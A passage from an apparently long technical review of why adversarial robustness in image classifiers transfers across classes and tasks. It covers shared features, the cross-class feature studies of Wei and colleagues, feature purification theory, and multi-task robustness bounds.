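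Neither conjecture is supported by a theorem, and the measurements do not certify robustness. Losch (2024) notes in *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, the dissertation that includes this work, that adversarial training provides only empirical robustness, which an attacker with enough time and computing power might still defeat.

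## The explanation by shared and reused features

A network does not need a separate set of detectors for cats and for trucks. It can recognise both partly from the same edges, curves and textures. If adversarial training on cats makes the network's response to these parts more stable, trucks may benefit as well. This compositional account of robustness transfer is a chain of four claims:

1. A deep network builds its evidence for a class out of simpler features.
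2. Different classes, and often different tasks, use many of the same features.
3. Adversarial training on some classes makes the features of those classes more stable under attack.
4. A class or task that uses the same features inherits their stability, even if nobody attacked its images during training.

Studies of ordinary transfer learning support the claims about building and sharing features, and experiments on robust features support the claim about adversarial training. The evidence that new tasks inherit robustness through these features is mostly indirect.

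### Reuse in ordinary networks

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how reusable the features in each layer are. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other set. As a control, they also retrained the upper layers on the original set, because splitting a network can hurt its performance even when the classes stay the same.

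The first two layers, which detect edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Copying the third layer as well lowered accuracy slightly, and copying the fourth to seventh lowered it more. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss also appeared in the control, where the classes did not change, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training and new upper layers could not relearn the fit. At layers 6 and 7, most of the loss came from features that were too specific to the old classes. Features also transferred less well when one set contained only man-made things and the other only natural ones.

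This is good evidence that classes share low-level features. But Shafahi and colleagues froze a robust network and replaced only its head, so they also kept the upper layers, which are the most specific. Shared edge detectors therefore cannot fully explain their result. The upper layers must also respond to something useful and fairly stable in the new images.

Pretrained weights can also help for reasons unrelated to feature reuse, such as having a suitable scale for training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tried to separate the two effects. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays, and compared the results with networks trained from random weights. Pretraining helped most on photographs, which resemble ImageNet. They then cut the downstream images into equal blocks and shuffled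 them. Smaller blocks destroy more of the shapes in an image but leave its pixel values unchanged.

On photographs and clip art, the advantage of pretraining shrank as the shuffled blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the network had been reusing detectors for visual features. On sketches it did not shrink. Pretraining also sped up learning at every block size, even when single pixels were shuffled. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this remaining benefit to low-level statistics, meaning properties of the pixel values that survive shuffling.

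Fine-tuning changed the upper layers most. For chest X-rays, the similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned features (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last group of layers. If a robust network's stability depends on its upper layers, these changes could be one reason it loses so much of that stability under full fine-tuning.

Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, used a more direct control. For each layer, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights, which preserves their scale but erases the features. On about 25,000 images of skin lesions, a small vision transformer had a recall of 0.576 from ordinary random weights, 0.607 from the matched random weights and 0.824 from the pretrained weights, so feature reuse clearly mattered. For a ResNet-50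 on a much larger set of chest X-rays, the three scores were almost identical (0.796, 0.794 and 0.800, on a different measure). Reuse mattered most for small datasets, for images similar to ImageNet and for transformers.

None of these three studies tested its networks against attacks, so they support the idea that classes share features but don't show that the shared features are stable. When the source features are frozen, the downstream network certainly reuses them, so the only question is why they resist attack. After full fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the network still reuses them, though Zhang and colleagues found that some robustness to very small perturbations survived. Repeating the control experiment of Matsoukas and colleagues with a robust source network would show whether that robustness came from reused features or only from the scale of the weights.

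### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a definition of what adversarial training should keep and discard. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

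$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of x. Suppose the average agreement is 0.5. If an attacker can lower it by at most 0.2, to 0.3, the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.9, to −0.4, the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including fragile ones, while adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can reverse.

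To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new CIFAR-10 training set. For each image x, they started from an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until the robust network gave it nearly the same features as x, and gave it the label of x. Only features that the robust network uses should predict the labels in this set. A new network trained on it in the ordinary way was substantially robust on the original test images, although its training included no adversarial examples. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Other architectures gave the same results.

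They also showed that fragile features can carry a lot of information. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then used that class as its label. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on these images did well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

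The experiment with the robust network supports the claim that adversarial training selects stable features and shows that another network can acquire robustness from those features alone. But both networks learned the same ten classes, so the experiment does not test whether robustness carries over to new classes.

The definition also does not require a feature to be a recognisable part of an object. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a useful, fragile feature could be a mixture of a robust feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing. The feature h₂ = x₃ + 10x₂ in the three-coordinate example is such a mixture. They argue that such mixtures cannot explain their results, because if they did, a network trained on the mislabelled images would have failed on the ordinary test images.

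Other researchers dispute how much of adversarial vulnerability this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that do not directly use non-robust features and seem to exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. The compositional account does not explain why protection against these bugs should carry over, because they are not features that several classes share.

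Robust and non-robust features are also hard to separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of larger, stable patterns, such as the whiskers in a cat's face. They trained a network on mislabelled images like those described above, so that it would learn only non-robust features. They tested it on images in which only the features of a robust network should predict the class. The network did better than guessing, which it should not have done if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

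On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network scored between 21% and 23% on test sets made with robust networks of different strengths. Because some robust features might have leaked into its training, Springer and colleagues also trained a network on images whose robust features pointed to the wrong class, and it scored between 11% and 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, the same control scored between 22% and 24%. The overlap is therefore small on CIFAR-10 but clearer on ImageNet.

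This entanglement makes the compositional account somewhat more plausible. Adversarial training may only have to make the network detect familiar parts of an image more stably, rather than find new ones, and those parts can occur in many classes. The entanglement also makes the account harder to test, because an experimenter who removes the fragile features may disturb the stable ones too.

### Cross-class features during adversarial training

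Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked for features that adversarially trained networks share between classes. A cross-class feature is one that a network uses as evidence for more than one class, while a class-specific feature is evidence for only one. Their example of a cross-class feature is wheels, which cars and trucks have in common.

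Their measure uses the fact that a linear head computes each class score as a sum. Feature j contributes its value times its weight for the class. If the feature has the value 2 and its weight for "car" is 1.5, it adds 3 to the score for "car". The list of these contributions is the image's attribution vector. Wei and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Attack every test image and compute its attribution vector for its correct class.
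2. Average these vectors over all the images of class i, which gives A_i.
3. Compute the cosine similarity C[i,j] of the average vectors for each pair of classes.
4. Add up the positive similarities to get a single number, the class attribution similarity (CAS).

$$C[i,j]=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2},\qquad \mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(C[i,j],\,0\big)$$

Two classes with average vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9, because both rely mainly on the same feature. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so CAS is at most 90.

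Wei and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. With an L∞ budget of 8, the network was most robust on test images at epoch 108. After that, its robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, which is called robust overfitting. They also trained networks with larger budgets.

| Training budget | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at most robust epoch | CAS at last epoch | Robust accuracy at the same three points |
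|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9%, 47.8%, 42.5% |
| 12 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8%, 38.7%, 34.1% |
| 16 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8%, 31.3%, 28.1% |

CAS rose until the network was at its most robust and then fell sharply. At a budget of 8, the average similarity between two classes was about 0.28 at the peak and 0.10 at the end, counting negative values as zero. CAS also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with an L2 budget, and in a small vision transformer. With an L∞ budget of 2, where there was little robust overfitting, CAS hardly changed.

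Wei and colleagues suggest that a network first learns both class-specific and cross-class features because both reduce its loss under attack. Once the loss is low, cross-class features make it harder to reduce the loss further. For example, a wheel in an image of a car also raises the score for "truck", but the usual training labels assign all the probability to "car". The network can reduce its training loss further by relying less on wheels and memorising training images. It then loses evidence that would have helped it tell a new car from a bird or a frog.

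If so, softer labels should help, because they let an image of a car count slightly as a truck. Wei and colleagues took such labels from a second network, a method called knowledge distillation. CAS and robust accuracy then differed little between the best and last epochs. The team also examined one-step adversarial training, in which robustness can suddenly collapse. After the collapse, CAS was 2.1 and robust accuracy was close to zero.

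For some images, maps of the regions that influenced a prediction fit this explanation. In one picture of a car, the most robust network responded to the whole car, including a wheel, while the overfitted network responded only to the roof. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that many features are not as easy to name as a wheel.

Their table also shows that CAS does not determine robustness. At every budget, the network was more robust at the last epoch than at epoch 10, even though its CAS was much lower. This is consistent with their hypothesis, since the network also gains class-specific features as it trains. The peak also came shortly after epoch 100, when they divided the learning rate by ten, which may have affected CAS and robustness separately. And CAS depends on the head as well as the extractor, so it can fall without any change in the features if the head's weights for different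 classes move apart.

The study supports the claim that robust networks use shared features. It does not test whether robustness carries over to classes that were not attacked during training, because Wei and colleagues attacked every class.

### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small mathematical model. Each input has six coordinates, three of them class-specific (x_E,1 to x_E,3) and three cross-class (x_C,1 to x_C,3). An input from class i has a normally distributed value with mean μ and variance σ² in x_E,i and in the two cross-class coordinates other than x_C,i. The remaining three coordinates are zero. Each cross-class coordinate is therefore present in two of the three classes. The classifier uses one weight for each kind of coordinate:

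$$f_i(x)=w_1\,x_{E,i}+w_2\sum_{j\neq i}x_{C,j},\qquad w_1,w_2\ge 0$$

An attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, where ε is less than μ/2. The loss is the score of the strongest rival minus the score of the correct class, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The worst attack lowers every coordinate that is present by ε and raises every absent one by ε. The average loss then simplifies to

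$$(2\varepsilon-\mu)\,w_1+\Big(2\varepsilon-\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)w_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(w_1^2+w_2^2\big)$$

The only difference between the two kinds of coordinate is the term σ/√π. Each rival shares one of the two cross-class coordinates present in the correct class, and the strongest rival is the one that shares the larger. The larger of two independent normal values exceeds their mean by σ/√π on average. The weights with the lowest loss are

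$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Training therefore drops the cross-class coordinates once ε exceeds ½(μ − σ/√π), but it always keeps the class-specific ones. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.36.

Another theorem shows that dropping these features reduces robustness. The probability that the correct class scores higher than another given class under every allowed attack rises as w₂ increases from 0 to w₁. With the same numbers and ε = 0.4, training sets w₂ to zero and this probability is about 66%, whereas it would be about 71% if w₂ equaled w₁. Wei and colleagues also prove that softer labels raise the threshold and increase w₂. If the labels give a tenth of the weight to the wrong classes, the threshold in this example rises from 0.36 to 0.41.

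Cross-class coordinates help here because they give a second, independent measurement for telling the correct class from the rival. Another class-specific coordinate with the same mean and variance would help just as much. The model also has no training set to overfit. It shows that a loss can give too little weight to shared evidence, but not how a network first learns that evidence and later loses it.

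More importantly for transfer, the model does not explain how features become stable. It assumes from the start that every coordinate moves by at most ε, and its attacker targets all three classes. A proof that robustness is inherited would have to show that training on some classes changes the features themselves, which is the aim of the theory of feature purification.

### Why sharing does not explain cats, cars and trucks

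If all classes share some features, attacking one class in training should protect the others to some extent. Losch and colleagues found such protection between every pair of classes in CIFAR-10. The simplest version of the account also predicts that classes with the most in common should protect each other best. Cars and trucks are an exception, since attacking either one protected the other less than attacking any other class did.

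Feature similarity alone could not explain these results, because the similarity C[i,j] is the same in both directions, while transfer depends on which class is attacked. Attacking cats gave trucks 53%, but attacking trucks gave cats only 3%. An explanation must also include differences in how easy classes are to protect and how useful they are to attack.

Compared with attacking cars, attacking cats added an average of about 17 points of robust accuracy for the other five animal classes and 15 for planes, ships and trucks. Cats might be more useful in general because they share features with more classes than cars do, but one would then expect their advantage to be clearly larger for other animals than for vehicles.

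The explanation still fits if the shared features that matter are very general, such as the edge features in the lowest layers that Yosinski and colleagues found to transfer best. But then it no longer predicts which pairs of classes robustness should carry over between. It also becomes hard to distinguish from the idea that adversarial training makes a network more stable in general.

### Other explanations

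Perhaps hard classes force a network to learn more varied features. A car may be easy to recognise from a few strong cues, while telling a cat from a dog under attack may require many weaker ones. This would explain why attacking cats helps more than attacking cars, whatever the other class is, and it agrees with Losch and colleagues' conjecture that diversity matters. It also complements the compositional account, because varied features can protect trucks only if the network uses some of them to recognise trucks. However, Losch and colleagues also found that random images worked about as well as the hardest ones, so difficulty alone does not produce the benefit.

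General smoothing is a clearer alternative explanation. Adversarial training on cats might make the network respond less to any small change, whatever the image shows. Trucks would then gain robustness even if they shared no particular features with cats. The nearly uniform advantage of cats over cars fits this explanation well. But smoothing cannot be equally strong everywhere, because the stability of Nern and colleagues' robust ImageNet network varied greatly with the kind of image.

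Training on attacks against one class may also move the boundaries between classes without making the features more stable, for example if the network learns to answer "car" whenever an image looks perturbed. This could explain the poor transfer between cars and trucks. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) provides some support. In its robust CIFAR-10 network, attacks easily changed the prediction from one animal to another, but almost never from a vehicle to an animal. An excessive preference for "car" should therefore harm trucks more than an excessive preference for "cat" would.

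Cats and dogs do not fit this explanation, though. They are also easy to confuse, yet attacking cats gave dogs 25% robust accuracy, slightly more than attacking any other class did. Moved boundaries also cannot explain why robustness survives when a developer replaces the head. The new head has its own boundaries, so at least part of the transferred robustness must come from the extractor.

Artificial images would separate these explanations better than cats and trucks, because an experimenter could decide which parts each class contains. Suppose class A consists of parts 1 and 2, class B of parts 1 and 3, and class C of parts 3 and 4. B and C are equally hard to recognise, and training attacks only A. The explanations make different predictions:

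| Explanation | Robustness of B and C | After training a new head on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | B gains more than C | The difference remains |
| More varied features from hard classes | Both gain more if A is harder | The gain remains |
| General smoothing | B and C gain about equally | The gain remains |
| Moved boundaries | Depends on how easily each is confused with A | The gain largely disappears |

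Several of these mechanisms may operate together, so an intermediate result is quite likely. The experimenter could then vary the number of shared parts while keeping the difficulty of A fixed, and vice versa.

### Intervening on shared features

The evidence that shared features cause robustness transfer is correlational. CAS and robust accuracy rise and fall together during part of training, but a third factor could change both. A causal test would have to change only the shared features. For example, one could train a network with attacks on cats only, find the features that contribute most to both "cat" and "truck", and make only those fragile again. If trucks then lost much more robustness than they would from the same change to equally important features that cats do not use, sharing would be a cause.

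None of the experiments on cross-class features varies feature sharing alone. Softer labels raised CAS and robustness together, but they also change what the head learns and how confident the network becomes. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to build data that restrict which features are useful, but they didn't select those features by whether classes share them.

Bai and colleagues come closest to intervening on shared features. They removed the non-linear components of trained networks and compared the remaining input weights for each class. In robust networks, related classes had similar weights, and on CIFAR-10 the classes formed two groups, animals and vehicles. They then trained a network adversarially with an extra penalty that makes its outputs more similar for classes in the same group. The penalty changes how similarly the network treats related classes, but it acts on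 the outputs, not the features.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, best epoch | Accuracy under AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.20% | 46.58% | 41.90% |
| With the grouping penalty | 85.43% | 47.21% | 43.21% |

The clean accuracies are for the best epoch, where robustness improves by only 0.63 points, which could come from ordinary variation between training runs. At the last epoch, the gain is 1.31 points. Neither figure measures transfer, because training included attacks on every class.

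Bai and colleagues found that related classes also had similar weights in an adversarially trained linear classifier, which has no layers for combining parts into larger features. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 20.80%, compared with 4.36% after ordinary training. Similar treatment of related classes is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned to reuse stable parts.

Bai and colleagues also tested the penalty on subclasses that were missing from training. They took four broad groups from CIFAR-100 (fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people), trained the network on some subclasses of each, and tested whether it assigned the remaining subclasses to the right group. A robust ResNet-18 was right 82.50% of the time without the penalty and 84.75% with it, compared with 80.75% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Encouraging the network to treat related classes alike helped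 it with subclasses it had never seen, but they measured this only on clean images.

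## Feature purification: a model in which inheritance is proved

Two papers develop the theory of feature purification for simplified data and networks with one hidden layer. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves how adversarial training changes the hidden neurons. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model to prove that a new task can inherit the benefit.

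### Images as mixtures of a few items

Both works assume a sparse coding model, a common way of describing images, text and speech. Each input x is a mixture of a few patterns from a fixed collection, plus noise:

$$x = Mz+\xi$$

The columns of M are d perpendicular patterns that form the dictionary. In an image, these might be edges and patches of colour. The vector z lists how strongly each pattern is present, and ξ is random noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero, where k is much smaller than d. Each non-zero entry has a magnitude between 1/√k and 1 and can be positive or negative. Allen-Zhu and Li define the label as the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights of similar size.

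A network can solve this task with one neuron for each item. Each neuron measures how strongly its item is present and outputs that value if it exceeds a threshold, or zero otherwise. The network then adds up the outputs.

### How weak responses add up

Suppose there are 10,000 items, no noise, and a threshold of 0.05. An image contains 100 of the items, 55 with strength 0.1 and 45 with strength −0.1. The strengths sum to 1.0, and the label is the sign of that sum. If each neuron responds only to its own item, the network's score is also 1.0.

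Now suppose that each neuron also responds to every other item with a weight of 0.005. On the clean image, these weak responses mostly cancel. A neuron whose own item is absent has a response of only 0.005, so it outputs zero. The active neurons shift by about the same amount, and the score of 1.5 still gives the correct label.

An attacker then lowers the strength of all 10,000 items by 0.0004. The perturbation has an L2 length of 0.04, compared with 1 for the image. Each neuron's weak responses add up to a drop of 0.02. This is too small to switch any neuron on or off, but all 100 active neurons shift in the same direction. The score falls by 2.04, to about −0.5, and the label flips.

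With pure neurons, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.04. The most damaging attack of this length concentrates on the 100 active items and still lowers the score by only 0.4.

The threshold is essential because without it, all 10,000 pure neurons would pass on their small changes and the score would fall by 4. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that on some data of this kind, linear classifiers and polynomials of fixed degree do no better than guessing against L∞ attacks that a network with thresholds can withstand.

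### What adversarial training removes

Allen-Zhu and Li analyse gradient descent from random weights in a two-layer network with somewhat more neurons than items. Early in training, neurons that happen to start slightly closer to one item grow towards it. Gradient descent then adds a small amount of every other item to these neurons, because each item is correlated with the label on average. These small weights are of order k/d, and clean training does not remove them because they barely affect the network's output on clean inputs.

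The trained network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy at L2 budgets slightly below 1/√k. More training data does not help. The harmful direction depends on the data rather than on the network's initial weights, so the same perturbation also works against separately trained networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li then continue training the network adversarially with a one-step attack. They prove that it becomes almost perfectly robust to every perturbation within the budget, even though its weights change very little overall. Adversarial training keeps each neuron's main feature and removes the weak mixture, a process they call feature purification.

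They also note that clean training would reintroduce the mixture even if every neuron started out pure. This may be why fine-tuning all of a network's weights on clean images removes so much of its robustness.

### A new head on purified neurons

Xing and colleagues analyse fixed-feature transfer, using the hidden layer as the feature extractor. In the example, the new label might depend on the same items but count half of them negatively. The new head then reverses the signs of those neurons' outputs. An image still activates only 100 neurons, so an attack of length 0.04 still changes the score by at most 0.4. The same neurons make any head with weights of similar size robust.

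Their Proposition 6.1 expresses this as a difference in loss. Let L₀ and L_ε be the expected downstream losses without and with an attack of size ε, once clean training has found the best head. If adversarial pretraining has perfectly purified the hidden layer, then

$$L_\varepsilon-L_0=\Theta\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{k}\big)+O(\psi)$$

Here Θ means "of the same order as", and O(ψ) is an error from noise and from neurons the threshold treats wrongly. By the same proposition, some hidden layer with the lowest possible *clean* pretraining loss gives a downstream model for which this difference is much larger. The proof is two sentences long because an earlier lemma about the effect of an attack holds for any head.

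The result depends on the following assumptions:

- Both tasks have the same dictionary M. The labels and the distribution of the items' strengths may change, but the items themselves may not.
- In both tasks, the strengths of the items are independent and identically distributed, with positive and negative values equally likely. About k of the d items are active, k is much smaller than d, and the noise is Gaussian.
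- In supervised pretraining, the label depends on a weighted sum of all the items, with weights of similar size.
- The network has one hidden layer with many more neurons than there are items. Its thresholds block noise but let active items through.
- Each neuron responds to at most m items, where m is much smaller than d/k. Its non-zero weights have similar sizes, and all neurons that respond to an item do so with the same sign.
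- Adversarial pretraining reaches the lowest possible loss, and each neuron responds to exactly one item.
- The developer retrains only the output weights and finds the best ones for the whole downstream distribution, not just for a finite sample. No item has an unbounded weight in the new head.
- The attacker has an L2 budget of order 1/(log d · √(mk)), too small to switch neurons on or off. The analysis extends to L∞ attacks only for some dictionaries, such as one in which each item is a single input value.

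The shared dictionary is the strongest assumption. If the new images consist of different patterns, representing an image with only a few of them may take thousands of items from the old dictionary. Many of the network's neurons could then be active at once, and an attacker could use them all. This might be why Nern and colleagues' robust ImageNet network had such unstable features on pictures of clothing, but nobody has measured whether the two datasets share a dictionary.

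Perfect purification is also an assumption. For supervised pretraining, Xing and colleagues prove that the lowest adversarial loss requires almost all neurons to be pure, but the proposition assumes that every neuron is. Their theorems describe the best possible networks rather than those that training finds. Allen-Zhu and Li do analyse training, but only for a single task.

The result for clean pretraining shows only that a fragile solution exists. If the new task in the example reverses the sign of a random half of the items, the weak responses largely cancel in the new score, and the network with mixed neurons is almost as robust as the one with pure neurons. Real networks with ordinary pretraining usually transfer almost no robustness, so this simple version of the model does not explain their fragility on new tasks.

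The proposition also gives no direct result about robust accuracy. At the permitted budget, the purified network's loss increases by order 1/(log d · √m). In the construction that Xing and colleagues use for supervised pretraining, the fragile network's loss increases by order 1/log d. The purified network's increase is smaller by a factor of about √m, but both approach zero as d grows, so the comparison does not show near-perfect accuracy for one network and complete failure for the other.

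### Pretraining without labels

Xing and colleagues extend the analysis to contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. The network receives pairs of inputs and learns to tell whether they are two views of the same image or come from different images.

An attack on one view of a matching pair does little damage through mixed neurons, because items absent from one view are also absent from the other and contribute nothing to the comparison. In a pair from different images, however, the attack can add weak responses to items in the other image. Adversarial training therefore favours pure neurons mainly because of non-matching pairs.

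In a simulation with 1,000 items, increasing the number of items per neuron from one to ten raised the loss under attack on non-matching pairs from 0.83 to 0.99. The clean loss on those pairs stayed at about 0.74, and the loss on matching pairs did not change. The theorem for contrastive learning uses a quantity α to measure how much active and inactive items interfere with each other. Xing and colleagues link α to the number of items per neuron only by simulation, so the argument is less complete than for supervised learning.

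### Purification in trained networks

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They took layers of a ResNet-34 trained on clean images and continued with adversarial training. Most neurons' weights kept a similar direction, although robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. This fits the idea that a small part of each feature causes most of the fragility. However, the size of the change depends partly on when training stops. They stopped once accuracy matched that of an earlier robust network, because longer training could change individual neurons much more.

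They also tested whether images are sparse mixtures of a network's features. They could approximately rebuild images from about 4% of the first-layer features of a robust AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Features from ordinary networks gave less sparse reconstructions. Perturbations that fooled ordinary networks were denser mixtures of robust features than those that fooled robust networks, as the theory predicts.

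Another of their experiments shows a limit to inheritance. They trained the ResNet-34 adversarially, froze its lower layers, then reset the layers above and trained those on clean images. Robust accuracy was 0%, even though the task had not changed. This result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Xing and colleagues that a network of any depth is robust if its first layer is purified. More plausibly, every clean-trained layer can form new mixtures from the pure features below it.

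Retraining only the last layer preserves much more robustness. Xing and colleagues adversarially pretrained ResNet-18 networks, then trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked the networks with PGD at an L∞ budget of 8.

| Pretraining dataset | Adversarial pretraining method | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 84.7% | 42.9% |
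| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 64.9% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Contrastive | 74.9% | 18.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Supervised | 32.3% | 13.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Contrastive | 77.4% | 15.0% |

Networks with ordinary supervised pretraining had at most 0.1% robust accuracy, so some robustness carried over from every source. But the high figures come from pretraining on CIFAR-10 itself. With a different source dataset, robust accuracy was only a quarter to a half as high. Unshared items, incomplete purification or a poor fit to the new classes could each explain the drop, and the experiment does not show which did.

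Xing and colleagues also show that robust first-layer filters contain fewer colours and simpler shapes than ordinary ones. These pictures are consistent with purification, but they do not show whether the deeper features are pure or whether two datasets share them.

Purification therefore plausibly explains part of what happens in real networks, and it is consistent with the difference between freezing features and retraining them. It does not yet explain robustness on unattacked classes. Both proofs assume attacks on all the pretraining data, so neither shows that attacks on cats would purify the neurons a network needs to recognize trucks.

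### How training chooses between features

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, use a different model, in which an image consists of patches. Each class has one robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and one non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. They prove what a two-layer convolutional network learns from such images.

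The simulation has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. Early in training, each feature grows at a rate that depends on the sum of the cubes of its strengths. This sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature. An attacker who can change each input value by 1.2 can then replace that feature with another class's.

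Adversarial training starts the same way. But once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the training attack cancels that feature and it stops growing. The attack can only reduce the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, so the robust feature continues to grow and eventually dominates. In the simulation, the change began around epoch 150. Li and Li prove that the final network withstands almost all attacks within the budget on new images from the same distribution.

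They found a similar pattern on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using images rebuilt from the features of ordinary and robust networks. Ordinary networks mainly learned non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones. By contrast, in Allen-Zhu and Li's account, adversarial training cleans existing features but does not replace them.

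The analysis does not cover robustness transfer. Training and test images come from the same distribution, and there is no new task or head. Each class also has its own features, perpendicular to those of every other class, so robustness cannot pass from one class to another through shared features. Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

### Theorems about clean accuracy

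Two other theoretical works are easy to mistake for proofs of robustness transfer. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, study several source tasks and a target task whose class averages all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional input space. A two-layer linear network learns the subspace from the source tasks, then fits a new head to the target task. With ordinary training, the extra clean loss on the target task, compared with the best such network, is at most of order

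$$\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{n_{\text{target}}}}+\sqrt{\frac{r^2p}{nT}}$$

where T is the number of source tasks, n is the size of the smallest source dataset and n_target is the number of target examples. The first term is the cost of learning the new head, and the second is the cost of errors in the shared subspace.

Deng and colleagues prove that ordinary training is generally close to optimal for learning the subspace. Adversarial training helps only when the data have additional structure. For example, if some source tasks have a much clearer signal than others, L2 adversarial training gives the clearer tasks more influence on the subspace. This lowers the clean loss on the target task, but the theorem does not bound the loss under attack.

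In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues also focus on clean accuracy. They relate adversarial training to a limit on Fisher information, which here measures how quickly the features change as the input changes. The features of robust networks still contain enough information to approximately reconstruct images. Terzi and colleagues argue that some of this information is useless for the source task but useful for others. In their experiments, new linear heads on robust features had higher clean accuracy on tasks sufficiently different from the source task, and the advantage grew with the distance between the tasks.

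They also claim to show analytically that every model built on robust features is also robust. The three-coordinate example disproves this if calling features "robust" only means that the source classifier withstands attacks. If it means that the features are stable, the claim still needs a condition on the new head's margin.

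## Guarantees for new tasks drawn from a known family

The proof of feature purification covers one source task and one downstream task, and assumes that they share a dictionary. A network trained on many source tasks might learn what the tasks have in common. If it learned this common structure in a robust form, it would only have to learn the details specific to a new task from the same family. Several theorems formalize this idea and give the rate at which error under attack on the new task falls as the number of source tasks grows.

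### One extractor for many tasks

Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, prove such a theorem for networks with one feature extractor and a separate head for each task. There are T source tasks with n labelled inputs each, and a downstream task with m. An input has d values, and the extractor turns it into k features. For a CIFAR image and a ResNet-18, d is 3,072 and k is 512. Training has two stages:

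1. Train one extractor and T heads together on adversarial examples from all the source tasks.
2. Freeze the extractor and train a new head on adversarial examples from the downstream task.

The theorem bounds how many downstream inputs a developer needs to train a robust head on an already robust extractor. The second stage uses attacks on the downstream task, so this is not robustness transfer in the strict sense. The theorem gives no guarantee for a head trained on clean inputs.

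The excess risk is the gap in expected loss under attack between the finished network and the best extractor and head for the downstream task. The main theorem requires a Lipschitz loss, which changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the network's output. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(\mathcal H)}{nT}+\frac{d\,C(\mathcal F)}{n}}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,C(\mathcal F_0)}{m}}\;+\;\kappa$$

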